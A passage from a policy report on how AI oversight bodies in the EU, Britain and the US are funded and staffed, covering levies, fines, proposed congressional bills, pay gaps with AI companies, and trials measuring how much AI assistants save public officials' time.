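Sources also differ on the origin of the call for 160 staff by 2030. In May, Lawfare traced it to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models. In September, AI Founders attributed the same figure to an open letter from eight think tanks and dozens of experts. The letter's figure probably came from the report, which would make this one estimate rather than two. The organisations behind it want strong enforcement, so it is best read as an informed request.

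To get from 36 to 160 in four years, the unit would have to grow by about 45% every year. The money would be modest. If each person cost €200,000 a year, including equipment and overheads, 160 people would cost €32 million, less than half of what AISI was already due to receive. (That cost per person is an assumption, and heavy use of computing would raise it.)

The office's responsibilities are also growing. Lawfare explains that under the Commission's proposal to amend the AI Act, the office would be the only supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. AI Founders expects that with so few staff, the office will be selective about cases and rely on complaints, much as the British regulators do. It expects systematic enforcement to become possible once the team reaches even half of the 160.

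### Taxes, levies and fines

All of these bodies are funded mainly by general taxation, so no AI company can threaten to stop paying for its own oversight. But the bodies' budgets don't automatically grow with the industry. If the number of models doubled, CAISI would still have $10 million until Congress voted for a different amount.

A government can instead charge the companies. Many agencies already get a little of their money this way. Under the House bill, for example, the American trade-promotion agency is expected to collect $20 million in fees towards a budget of $440 million. Other regulators rely on the industry for much more. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when they apply for review of a new medicine, and they also pay yearly fees for medicines already on the market. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, and the fees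 rise in between to account for inflation and workload. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gets its budget from the financial firms it supervises. Each year it sets its budget and divides the cost among tens of thousands of firms, without a vote in Parliament on the amount.

Whether a levy keeps up with the industry depends on its details. The hypothetical body from the coverage-ratio example can illustrate this, assuming the same rises in workload, staff costs and output per person.

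| How the body gets its money | Budget afterwards | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Taxation, and the legislature leaves the budget alone | 20 million | 0.72 |
| A levy that raises a fixed total | 20 million | 0.72 |
| A levy on sales, and sales rise by 50% | 30 million | 1.08 |
| A levy on sales, and sales fall by 20% | 16 million | 0.58 |

A levy set at a fixed percentage of sales raises the most money when the industry booms and the least when it slumps. This is a problem for AI oversight because released models still need monitoring after their makers' sales fall. Some models, such as those that developers give away, also create work for regulators without generating sales. The FCA's method avoids the shortfall in a slump because it can spread the same total over a smaller industry, but it keeps up with growth only if someone decides to raise that total. A fee for each model reviewed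 would follow the workload most closely, if it reflected the cost of the review.

The usual objection to industry funding is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. An agency that depends on companies' fees may come to see them as its customers. Critics of the FDA point out that it negotiates its review-time targets with the industry before each renewal of the fees, and argue that this puts speed ahead of caution.

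Defenders of fees reply that a regulator gains nothing by being lenient, because the law requires companies to pay and the FDA keeps a drug company's application fee even when it rejects the drug. Tax-funded agencies also face pressure, since companies can lobby the legislators who set their budgets. An agency that can't afford to run its own tests has to rely on what companies tell it, which is also a form of capture.

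This reply seems right about compulsory levies in a large industry, but it is weaker for frontier AI, where so few companies would pay. Five companies paying $20 million each could fund the $100 million that Obernolte proposed, and they would hardly notice the expense. But if one of them moved its business elsewhere, or refused to pay while it fought the levy in court, the regulator would lose a fifth of its budget, a larger share than any single firm can withhold from the FCA. A reserve fund or a guaranteed minimum from general taxation would help, as would keeping the companies out of any negotiation over how fast the regulator must work.

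CAISSI and AISI could not simply start charging for their tests, because companies take part voluntarily and a bill would give them a reason to stop. A levy would need a law that makes companies pay it. OpenAI has instead asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money, according to ABC News. It may sincerely want competent testing, and it may also prefer a better-funded voluntary tester to a regulator with the power to block its models.

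Fines are a third possible source of money, and could be enormous, but they are a poor way to fund a regulator. Lawfare calculates that the maximum fine under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. That would pay for 160 officials at €200,000 each for about 280 years. But fines arrive years late if a company appeals, and they stop when companies obey the law. A regulator that kept its fines would also have a reason to prefer penalties to prevention. Governments therefore usually keep fines separate from regulators' budgets. The Commission's fines go into the general EU budget, and the FCA passes its fines to the Treasury after deducting the cost of enforcement. Growth in the AI industry thus raises the largest possible fine without raising the regulator's budget.

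### What the bills in Congress would require

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The paper compares powers but gives no budget or headcount for any of the three. The proposals assign different amounts of the work to the government, which largely determines what they would cost taxpayers.

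The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would need the most public staff. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also let CAISSI require limits on how fast a company's models improve. If the government put five evaluators in each of eight companies, at $300,000 a year per evaluator, they would cost $12 million a year, more than CAISSI's whole allocation. These numbers are invented but fairly modest, and the total excludes the cost of working on the limits, writing standards and going to court.

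The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but it would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act would also leave testing to these organisations, and it sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, from July, would have based each company's duties on its size and required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

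Outside verifiers could save the government a great deal of money if developers paid them, as companies pay their financial auditors. The White House has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The government would still need its own experts to decide who may act as a verifier and to recheck some of the results. Otherwise it couldn't tell if a verifier was careless or eager to please its clients. It would need fewer officials than under SAFE, but the number couldn't be close to zero.

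Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI is advancing so quickly. But a new regulator would need some of that time to hire people, and could hire them only if Congress appropriated the money at the start. None of the three bills is law, and CAISSI's experience suggests that passing one would not guarantee funding.

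### The opportunity cost of oversight

Some people think governments should put less effort into regulating AI, even if they could easily afford more. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this case about American state and local rules in terms of opportunity cost, meaning what is given up by choosing to regulate. It argues that regulation takes money to administer and reduces the output of companies that comply in the short run, and prevents some products and projects from being created in the long run. Cato worries most about broad rules on AI models themselves, because these affect every use of a technology that could improve work across the economy.

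The first part of this cost, the administrative budget, is negligible for the bodies described here. AISI costs about £3 a year for each of the 20 million households that may receive Britain's energy payment. The second part could be much larger. If oversight slowed AI adoption enough to reduce the productivity gain in Britain's official forecast by 1%, the government would lose £160 to £200 million a year, around three times AISI's planned budget, and private incomes would fall by more. Anyone who defends oversight as cheap has to count these losses too.

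The economic cost of oversight depends on what the overseer can do. AISI can't delay a release, so it probably can't cost the economy much more than its own budget. A licensing system such as MONITOR's could cost far more, since every model would wait for approval. Oversight also prevents losses. The Treasury argues that Britain will get the economic benefits of AI only if its infrastructure and businesses can withstand AI-enabled attacks. No one has measured the costs and the prevented losses well enough to say which are larger, and the answer surely differs from rule to rule. Cato's advice to check what existing law covers before passing new laws fits with what the British regulators told Parliament about discrimination.

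The opportunity-cost argument does not generally support a small budget for a regulator that can already hold up products. A licensing office that can review 20 models a year but receives 30 applications would have a backlog of 20 after two years, and a company that applied then would wait a year for its review to begin. Hiring 50% more reviewers from the start would prevent the backlog, at a trivial cost compared with that of delaying a useful product by a year. Drug companies faced similarly slow reviews before 1992, which is largely why they agreed to pay the FDA's fees.

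## Hiring and keeping people who understand AI

Hiring more reviewers can clear a regulator's backlog only if enough qualified people want the job, and an AI boom makes such people harder to find. As AI companies earn and invest more, engineers who can improve models become worth more to them, so they bid up pay for everyone with similar skills, including people who could test models for a government. Public employers mostly use fixed pay scales, which politicians revise slowly and rarely for one profession.

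If a public body matches market pay, the cost of a staff-year (w in the coverage ratio) rises and the same budget pays for fewer experts. If its pay rules forbid that, w stays the same, but posts stay empty or go to less skilled people. The coverage ratio then looks better than it should, because it is calculated as if the body could hire as many experts as it can afford.

### What AI experts earn

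*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, compares federal pay with pay at AI companies. In 2025 the General Schedule, the pay scale for most American civil servants, stopped at $195,200. Awards and bonuses could raise the total to at most $250,600. The median software engineer at an AI company earned more than $500,000, according to Levels.fyi, a website that collects pay reports from technology workers. The $10 million that Congress approved for CAISI for fiscal 2026 would pay for 51 people at the General Schedule's ceiling or 20 at the AI companies' median, before any spending on pensions or computing.

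British pay is more flexible. The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, open until the end of September 2026, offered £65,000 to £145,000 to researchers and engineers who would try to break the safeguards on frontier models. The pay combines an ordinary civil-service salary with a "technical allowance", which at the top level adds £70,395 to a base of £74,605.

Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025) found adverts for jobs at the office offering $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay very little tax. The European Commission (2026) has since invited applications for about 40 contract posts there in 2027, with technology specialists in a grade called Function Group IV. A notice on EU Bubble Jobs for a different Commission job at that grade lists basic pay of €4,449 to €6,445 a month.

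| Employer and post | Yearly pay | Rough dollar value |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies, median software engineer | over $500,000 | over $500,000 |
| US civil service, General Schedule ceiling, 2025 | $195,200 | $195,200 |
| AISI, red-team researcher or engineer, 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 | $87,000–$195,000 |
| EU AI Office, adverts seen in 2025 | not given in euros | $55,000–$120,000 |
| European Commission, Function Group IV basic pay, 2025 | €53,000–€77,000 | $63,000–$91,000 |

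These jobs are only roughly comparable. The company figure includes shares, which may lose value, and mostly reflects American pay, so an engineer in London probably gives up less by joining AISI than the table suggests. Even so, differences in tax or pensions are far too small to close the gap. Mahmood cites reports that Meta offered packages worth up to $1.5 billion. Such offers matter less to governments than median pay does, because an overseer needs dozens of good specialists rather than the few most sought-after researchers.

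AISI's special allowance brings its top pay to about $195,000, almost exactly the American ceiling that Mahmood considers uncompetitive. That maximum has not risen since an earlier AISI advert, reposted on JobLeads, which also offered up to £145,000, with a base of £68,770. The base has since grown by 8%, but the allowance has shrunk by the same number of pounds. AISI has nevertheless recruited well, so something other than pay must be helping it.

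### Why posts stay empty

Low pay was one of several reasons the AI Office had difficulty hiring in 2025. Transformer reports that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff had to be EU citizens, and the office faced political pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that there were few European AI experts and that many had moved to the United States or to European cities other than Brussels.

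Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* criticised the office for having neither a head of its AI safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser a little over 100 days after it was set up. Both posts were still empty in 2025, according to Transformer, although the deadline for adviser applications had passed in December 2024.

The office attracted some strong specialists, including one from Google and one from AISI. But it also lost at least two people to AISI that year, so overseers compete for staff with each other as well as with companies. At the time, it had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of the year. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* describes a later reply to the European Parliament, in which the Commission put the total at more than 140, including over 40 in the safety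 unit. If both counts cover the same kinds of staff, the office had grown by roughly 15 people rather than 35. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that still put the safety unit at about 40 people in September 2026.

The 40 contract posts planned for 2027 could help considerably, though they cover enforcement generally and won't all go to the 36-person unit that Stan counted in July. If they did, the unit would have 76 people, close to half of the 160 that outside experts want. The posts also depend on the EU's next budget, and the Commission has reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. The contract in the EU Bubble Jobs notice lasts three years and can't be extended beyond six. If the AI Office hires on the same terms, it will have to let its specialists go just as they become experienced.

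National authorities in the EU may be worse off. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act, told a conference in May 2025 that countries already struggling to fund their data protection agencies were losing technical staff to companies that paid far more. He expected authorities to need at least two to three years to build capacity (Riley, 2025, *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise*).

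The AI Security Institute avoids several of these obstacles by design. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, told Transformer that the government had set it up to work like a start-up, free from much of the usual bureaucracy. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. By August 2025 it had about 250 staff, around 90 of them technical, and had hired senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It advertises access to unreleased models, plenty of computing power and opportunities to publish research, which few public employers can offer.

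The comparison doesn't show which of these advantages matters most. AISI also started with more than twice the AI Office's money, and it is in London, where many AI researchers live. It has no law to enforce, which makes its work more like research and probably more attractive to researchers. Still, faster hiring and looser nationality rules would cost the EU very little to try, even if pay is the larger obstacle.

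Vacancies can arise without competition from industry, as an American case shows. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, examines the Pentagon's Responsible AI programme, which aims to make the military's AI systems safe and trustworthy. According to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a 2023 memo authorised 10 posts for the programme, including an AI ethicist, but officials had filled only three by February 2026. By April, 29 of the programme's 64 planned pieces of work were incomplete.

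The officials explained to GAO that the Pentagon had moved their parent office to a lower place in its hierarchy in August 2025, and that they were "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during the reorganisation. The programme's coordinating council had also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities. Better salaries would have done little about either problem. The case concerns a government overseeing its own use of AI (378 uses across the department, by its officials' count) rather than overseeing AI companies.

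The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to address the programme's staffing needs, but it may find that difficult. GAO's earlier audit *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which jobs required AI skills. GAO's recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026. Until the Pentagon acts on them, neither it nor Congress can know how many AI experts the department lacks.

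### Bankers and bank regulators

Finance is the best-studied example of a booming industry that competes with its own regulators for staff. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) models workers of differing ability who choose between banking and regulation. Some value regulatory work for its own sake or for the training it provides. The model predicts that bankers will on average be more skilled than regulators and that their pay will depend more on performance. It also predicts that in a boom, banks will draw the best workers away from regulation and misbehaviour in banking will increase.

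A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a regulator's most skilled staff leave first. Suppose workers' skill is spread evenly from 1 to 5, and banks pay $100,000 for each point of skill. The regulator pays everyone $200,000, and each worker values public service at another $50,000. People with skill below 2.5 choose the regulator. If a boom raises bank pay to $125,000 per point, the cutoff drops to 2, and the regulator loses the most skilled third of its staff. To keep them all, it would have to raise salaries by 31%, more than the 25% rise at the banks, because the value people place on public service hasn't grown with bank pay.

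Bond and Glode's result is theoretical, so it gives no estimate of how many people an AI boom will draw out of government. It suggests, however, that headcount is a poor guide to the damage. Bond and Glode note that financial regulation accounted for more than a third of the spending and staff devoted to regulating American business, while finance contributed about 10% of GDP. Many commentators still doubted the quality of financial regulation.

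The chance to serve the public may draw AI researchers into government more than it draws bankers, since many researchers worry about the technology and want to make it safer. But AI companies appeal to the same motive. Mahmood points out that many leading researchers choose an employer for its mission or ideology, and a safety team inside a company offers a mission and pays much more than government does.

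People also move between government and industry during their careers, which is known as the revolving door. The usual fear is that regulators go easy on companies that might hire them later. A more favourable theory is that regulators enforce the rules vigorously to show future employers how skilled they are. Companies that hire former regulators may also learn from them how to comply.

Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found some support for the favourable theory. They tracked executives who had worked at American financial regulators. In the quarter after a financial firm hired one, measures of the firm's risk fell significantly and its risk-management activity increased, especially if the new executive came from an agency that directly monitored such risk. Unregulated firms showed no such change. Shive and Forster also found that a firm's share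 price rose by an average of 0.6% relative to its industry on the day it announced such a hire.

The fall in risk suggests that former regulators brought useful skills with them, but a firm may also hire a former regulator because it has already decided to be more careful. The rise in share prices is harder to interpret, since investors would welcome either better risk management or connections at the agency.

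Neither result measures how strictly the agencies enforced the law. A study by deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) comes closer. They followed lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator, and found that cases tended to involve more intense enforcement when the lawyers later left for private law firms, though there were some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. On balance, the financial evidence better supports the idea that movement spreads skill than the idea that it weakens enforcement. But the agency still loses the person, and a former regulator who makes a bank safer is no longer checking other banks.

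It would be risky to assume that AI will follow the same pattern. An American bank examiner has thousands of possible employers and gains little from being lenient towards any one, but an expert on frontier models has perhaps half a dozen and may test all of their products. Governments can require officials to wait before joining a company they have overseen, but this makes the public job less attractive to people who take it partly to advance their careers. A short waiting period on full pay would deter fewer of them, but it would cost more.

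### Paying, borrowing and contracting

A government can compete on salary without raising everyone's pay. The US personnel office can already approve "critical position pay" above the normal maximum. Mahmood proposes going further by letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the ordinary pay and hiring rules, as the Pentagon can for a limited number of specialists. Raising 20 people from the General Schedule ceiling to $500,000 each would cost about $6.1 million a year. That is trivial for the federal government but more than half of CAISI's 2026 allocation, so an exemption from the pay rules would help the centre only if it came with more money.

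AISI's experience suggests that governments can recruit well without matching the companies' pay. A moderate pay rise may be enough for people who would like to work in government but can't afford so large a pay cut. Special pay scales cause resentment among lawyers and investigators who do equally necessary work for less. They also lose value unless they are updated regularly, as AISI's maximum has.

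Secondments, in which people work for the government temporarily, avoid some of the cost. Under an American programme for people from universities and non-profit organisations, the home institution can pay part of the salary. The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, recruits groups of 1,000 technologists for one or two years. More than 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month, or about 35 for each place. This suggests that low pay doesn't put everyone off, although expressing interest is easy and many of those people surely lacked the right skills.

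The main weakness of short terms is that the organisation loses institutional memory, which is what it knows about its cases, methods and contacts through its staff and records. If a newcomer needs six months to become fully useful, the organisation loses up to a quarter of the value of a two-year term while the newcomer learns, and up to half the value of a one-year term. Short terms do the most harm to investigations that continue after the investigators leave.

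Secondees from AI companies also have divided loyalties. Mahmood would like a "Tech Force Reserve" whose members could serve for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private jobs. That could work well for helping an agency install software, which is closer to what Mahmood has in mind, but it would be a poor way to staff a body that tests the reservists' own employers. Mahmood also says that rules on selling company shares hinder recruitment. They probably do, but a tester whose savings depend on a company's share price has a reason to want its model to pass.

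Agencies can avoid pay scales by contracting out evaluations, because they buy a piece of work instead of employing the person who does it. They can hire a biosecurity laboratory for a single test, so they don't need to keep specialists in every field. AISI's red team sometimes works with Gray Swan, an AI security company, as well as with developers. But contractors come from the same small pool of experts and may also want business from the companies they examine. An agency that uses contractors still needs some experts of its own, as it would with the outside verifiers in the bills before Congress. There is little evidence on how contracted evaluations compare with in-house ones.

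### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a much larger role for private experts. The government would decide what regulation must achieve, such as keeping some kind of accident below a set rate, and license private companies to regulate AI developers. Each developer would have to buy the services of one of these companies. The private regulators would write detailed requirements, build tools to check compliance, and compete on price and quality. The government would supervise them and could take away their licences.

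Private regulators would help with the shortage of public experts because they could pay market salaries from their fees. They would also have a commercial incentive to invent better methods of oversight, an incentive that civil servants on fixed pay scales mostly lack. Their role would go well beyond that of the verification organisations in the FRONTIER and MONITOR bills, since they would design much of the regulation as well as check compliance.

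The main objection is that developers would choose whichever regulator asked least of them. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities and could take their business to a competitor. Hadfield and Clark recognise the danger but argue that a lenient regulator would miss the government's targets and lose its licence.

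That answer is convincing for harms that happen often enough to count. If one regulator's clients have twice as many accidents as another's, officials will notice. It is much weaker for rare disasters, because a careless regulator could have a perfect record until the first one. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, and would need its own AI experts to do so. The government could reduce regulators' incentive to be lenient by assigning them to developers, but that would also remove much of the competition the proposal relies on.

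Others would rather have less specialised regulation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, warns that agencies rely on industry for expertise and that the largest companies end up shaping the rules. Dickinson would mostly leave AI to general law, such as the law on fraud, contracts and compensation for harm, which courts apply to every technology. Governments would then employ fewer experts. But courts would still need expert witnesses, and courts mostly act after someone has been harmed. That may be good enough for a faulty product, but it is little help with a model that could assist in a biological attack.

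### Whether AI tools can replace the missing experts

AI tools could ease the shortage by doing some of the experts' work, most likely where checking an answer takes much less skill than producing it. For example, finding a way to break into a test computer once required a specialist. If an AI tool finds an attack, an official who isn't a specialist can run it to see whether it works.

Much oversight work is harder to check. An AI tool can summarise a company's long argument that its model is safe and list possible weaknesses. But the most serious flaw may be a risk missing from both the company's argument and the tool's list, and an official without expertise is unlikely to notice the omission. Zenner made a similar point about the AI Act, saying that authorities need "some real experts" to understand what companies tell them.

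GAO (2026) states in its AI strategy that AI cannot replace the first-hand evidence its auditors gather from site visits and from talking to the people involved, and that humans will stay involved in critical decisions. GAO's reputation depends on Congress trusting its findings, so it has more reason than most agencies to be careful with AI. The need for auditors to gather evidence in person seems likely to outlast doubts about AI's competence, because even a very capable system can't report on a meeting or a laboratory it can't observe.

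For now, AI tools are therefore more promising for getting more from the experts an agency already has. This helps AISI, with its 100 or more technical staff, far more than it helps an authority that has none. AI tools could also make hiring harder. If AI lets one engineer do the work of two, a company can afford to pay that engineer more, while a public body with the same tools usually has to keep to its pay scale. Pay could instead fall if AI came to do most of the companies' research and they needed fewer engineers. Governments would then find experts much easier to hire, if they still had the money and the posts.

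## How much work AI saves public officials

In the coverage ratio, *a* is the number of tasks one official completes in a year. In the invented example, AI raised it by 30%. Governments have tested AI assistants with tens of thousands of officials since 2024, which provides some real figures to compare with that guess. Most of these figures are the officials' own estimates of the minutes they saved, and very few trials counted what the officials produced.

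### The trials of 2024 and 2025

In a British trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024, 20,000 staff in twelve public organisations had licences for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) puts the average saving at 26 minutes a day, based on a survey that 7,115 users answered towards the end of the trial. Each user chose a range, from less than five minutes to more than an hour, and the average counts each answer as the midpoint of its range, or as 60 minutes for the top one. About 17% of users had noticed no clear saving, but 82% did not want to go back to working without Copilot.

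Australia had tried Copilot earlier, from January to June 2024. Global Government Forum's *Australian government workers save an hour a day* (2024) puts the trial at 7,600 staff in more than 60 agencies, while The Decoder's *Australian government pilots Microsoft Copilot with mixed results* puts it at nearly 6,000 licences in 56 agencies.

The widely cited saving of an hour a day applies only to particular tasks, such as summarising information or writing a first draft, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Key insights*. The agency calls its figures a likely upper bound because they assume that people do each task every day. An official who did all nine listed activities daily would save 6.3 hours by these figures, which is most of a working day.

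Pennsylvania gave ChatGPT to 175 employees of 14 state agencies during a year that ended in March 2025. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Lessons from Pennsylvania’s Generative AI Pilot with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that users estimated in an exit survey that they saved 95 minutes a day by using it for about 35 minutes. Of the 175 employees, 136 gave feedback. The participants had volunteered, and the state warns that they do not represent its workforce. They had expected to use ChatGPT for six tasks on average but reported using it for about half as many. One participant who asked it for relevant court cases found that its legal answers were "almost never correct".

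Software developers in the British government reported saving 56 minutes a day with AI coding assistants. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* adds that the official report warned of optimism bias in such estimates.

If officials spent all the saved time on more of the same work, saving 26 minutes in a 7.4-hour day would raise output by about 6%. Pennsylvania's 95 minutes would raise it by about 27%, slightly less than the invented 30%. These trials mostly used models from 2024, so they are poor evidence of what AI can do now, though they are more useful for showing how easily a measurement can go wrong.

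### Why saved minutes are not extra output

Only 36% of the licence holders in the British trial answered the survey. If the rest saved no time, the average saving would be 9 minutes a day instead of 26. That is surely too pessimistic, since about 80% of licence holders were using Copilot at least monthly. But people who liked Copilot may well have been more likely to answer, which would make the 26-minute figure too high.

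The trial also had no comparison group. In June 2025, the government reported the results to Parliament and called the methodology "robust" (UK Parliament, *AI in Government*, 2025). The Government Digital Service was more cautious and advised readers to consider self-reported savings alongside other research on how reliable such figures are.

The Department for Work and Pensions, one of the twelve organisations, later compared staff with and without Copilot in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). In the trial, 3,549 head-office staff had Copilot between October 2024 and March 2025. The department surveyed 1,716 of them and 2,535 colleagues without it, then adjusted statistically for differences in their jobs, backgrounds and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. This is better evidence than the 26-minute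 estimate, but the licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, and nobody had measured how long the tasks took before the trial.

An AI assistant can also create work. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) accounts for this most carefully. The department had 1,000 licences from October to December 2024 and gave about 30% of them to randomly chosen staff. It asked everyone to keep a diary for a week, and 300 people returned usable ones. Its analysts subtracted time people spent on output they never used, or on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. Multiplying the average saving for each task by the number of times it appears in the diaries gives roughly 1,400 hours before those adjustments and 600 after, so the adjustments removed more than half of the apparent saving.

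The remaining 600 hours come to about 24 minutes per person per working day, which is close to the cross-government figure, so the people who answered that survey may not have exaggerated much. It is harder to establish whether the time they saved led to anything useful.

Measuring only the time saved can overstate AI's benefits, because the work may be worse. The business department watched 11 people do short tasks, some with Copilot and some without, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used it. Copilot users summarised reports better and in under 13 minutes, compared with 42 for the others. They made slides almost eight minutes faster, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. With Excel they were slower and less accurate. Eleven people are too few to establish much, but a survey of minutes saved would have counted the inaccurate slides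 as a benefit.

Checking AI output also takes time. Some Australian officials reread everything Copilot wrote because they feared it had invented facts, and up to 7% of those surveyed said Copilot added time to a task. Managers may not know what needs checking. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* reports that 61% of managers could not confidently identify Copilot's output.

Some British officials spent the time they saved on more strategic work, and others on training or a lunchtime walk. In Australia, about 40% of participants said they could spend more time on higher-value work. A few minutes saved on each of several emails are difficult to use, because each gap is too short to open a new investigation.

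The business department found no robust evidence that time savings had led to higher productivity. Colleagues without Copilot, whom it interviewed as a comparison group, had not noticed an improvement either. The department explains that measuring productivity was not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on the question, so these findings do not prove that the tool failed.

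A tool can be worth buying and still add very little capacity. According to iTnews' *Treasury M365 Copilot review estimates 13-minute efficiency gain*, the Australian Treasury estimated that a licence for a mid-level official would pay for itself if it freed 13 minutes a week for more valuable work. That is about half a percent of a working week. A finance ministry would be making a serious mistake if it concluded that it needed fewer people because the tool was worth the money.

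### Trials that measured the work

The most useful trial for judging AI oversight took place at a financial regulator, the Central Bank of Ireland. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with 143 of the bank's staff. Participants chose either a documents task or a data task and did a practice version without AI. The researchers then randomly gave some of them a tool based on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used the tool, but participants timed themselves.

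In the documents task, staff answered questions about an insurance company's solvency report, a kind of reading supervisors do all the time. Staff with AI took 33 minutes on average, compared with 50 for staff without it, and their answers scored 17% higher. At that speed, a person could complete about 50% more of these tasks per hour. In the data task, which used a large insurance dataset, staff with AI scored 12% lower and were no faster.

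Staff who had done badly on the practice task gained the most from AI. The tool helped when the answer was in one section of the report, but did worse when people had to combine information from across the report. This weakness mattered a great deal for oversight, because a company's account of its own safety may look sound in every section and still contradict itself. Newer models are much better with long documents, so the weakness has probably shrunk.

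Experiments outside government have had similar results. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, finds that AI reliably makes people write faster in laboratory trials, but its effect on quality is mixed. Laboratory tasks also often lack realism, according to the review. Even the Irish experiment lasted about an hour per person and involved no colleagues, deadlines or consequences.

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026), a Brazilian study of real cases, reports that the average time per case in one government office fell by 18.2% between 2023 and 2024, from 17.92 days to 14.66. From this it calculates a "released capacity" of 22.3%, enough for 352 more cases. But the office didn't process those extra cases. It handled 1,581 cases in 2024, 9.8% fewer than the year before, and cases tend to move faster when there are fewer of them.

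The office may still have become more productive. It ended the year with no case in its inbox more than ten days old, so it had probably run out of cases rather than slowed down. It also produced 22.6% more official letters. But comparing two years can't separate the effect of AI from that of a lighter workload. A regulator with a long backlog would learn more from trying the same tools.

### Wider use in 2026, with few measured results

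Officials now use AI much more than they did during these trials. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026) reports that 68% of public employees surveyed in several countries had used generative AI at work. In Britain the share rose from 22% in 2023 to 55%. Massachusetts announced in February that it would offer ChatGPT to all 40,000 people in its executive branch, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

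The largest trial is in Japan, where the government is testing its own AI service, Gennai. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026) reports that users saved an estimated 1.83 hours a week, or 22 minutes a day. AiSeek notes that only 6,439 of the 180,000 officials covered by the trial answered the survey, and 31.2% of those rarely or never used Gennai.

| Trial | People behind the result | Comparison group | Result |
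|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, January–June 2024 | About 390 to 740 per activity | None | Up to about an hour a day on some tasks |
| Pennsylvania, March 2024–March 2025 | At most 136 | None | 95 minutes a day |
| UK cross-government, September–December 2024 | 7,115 | None | 26 minutes a day |
| UK business department, October–December 2024 | 300 | Small groups for interviews and observed tasks | No robust evidence of higher productivity |
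| UK work and pensions department, October 2024–March 2025 | 1,716 | 2,535 non-users, not randomised | 19 minutes a day |
| Central Bank of Ireland, published 2025 | 143 | Randomised | Documents 34% faster and better; data no faster and worse |
| Japan, 2026 | 6,439 | None | 22 minutes a day |

The Japanese figure falls between the two British figures of 19 and 26 minutes, which is surprising given how much AI models have improved since the British trials. Perhaps people still use the better models for the same small jobs, or perhaps time saved is the wrong measure. Some Japanese officials said their work took as long as before but was better, and a few spent more time on it because they could aim higher. A survey of time saved would not measure these benefits.

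AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little help, might produce much larger gains. An assistant helps an official write a summary faster, whereas an agent could read the whole file, check it against earlier cases and draft the letter. Japan began offering agents to its officials on 20 October. In November, 34 officials from 27 organisations were due to build prototype agents at a workshop with about 20 advisers from AI companies, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府職員が自らAIエージェントを試作* (2026). There appears to be no published trial of agents in government that measures output.

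The results of such a trial may come too late to be much help. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), an evaluation of another AI tool, came out on 28 September, eighteen months after the trial ended. At that pace, governments will be making decisions about current tools using evidence about tools that have fallen out of use.

### The bottleneck

Even if agents make some tasks five times faster, as optimists claim, the whole process will speed up by much less when other parts take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967.

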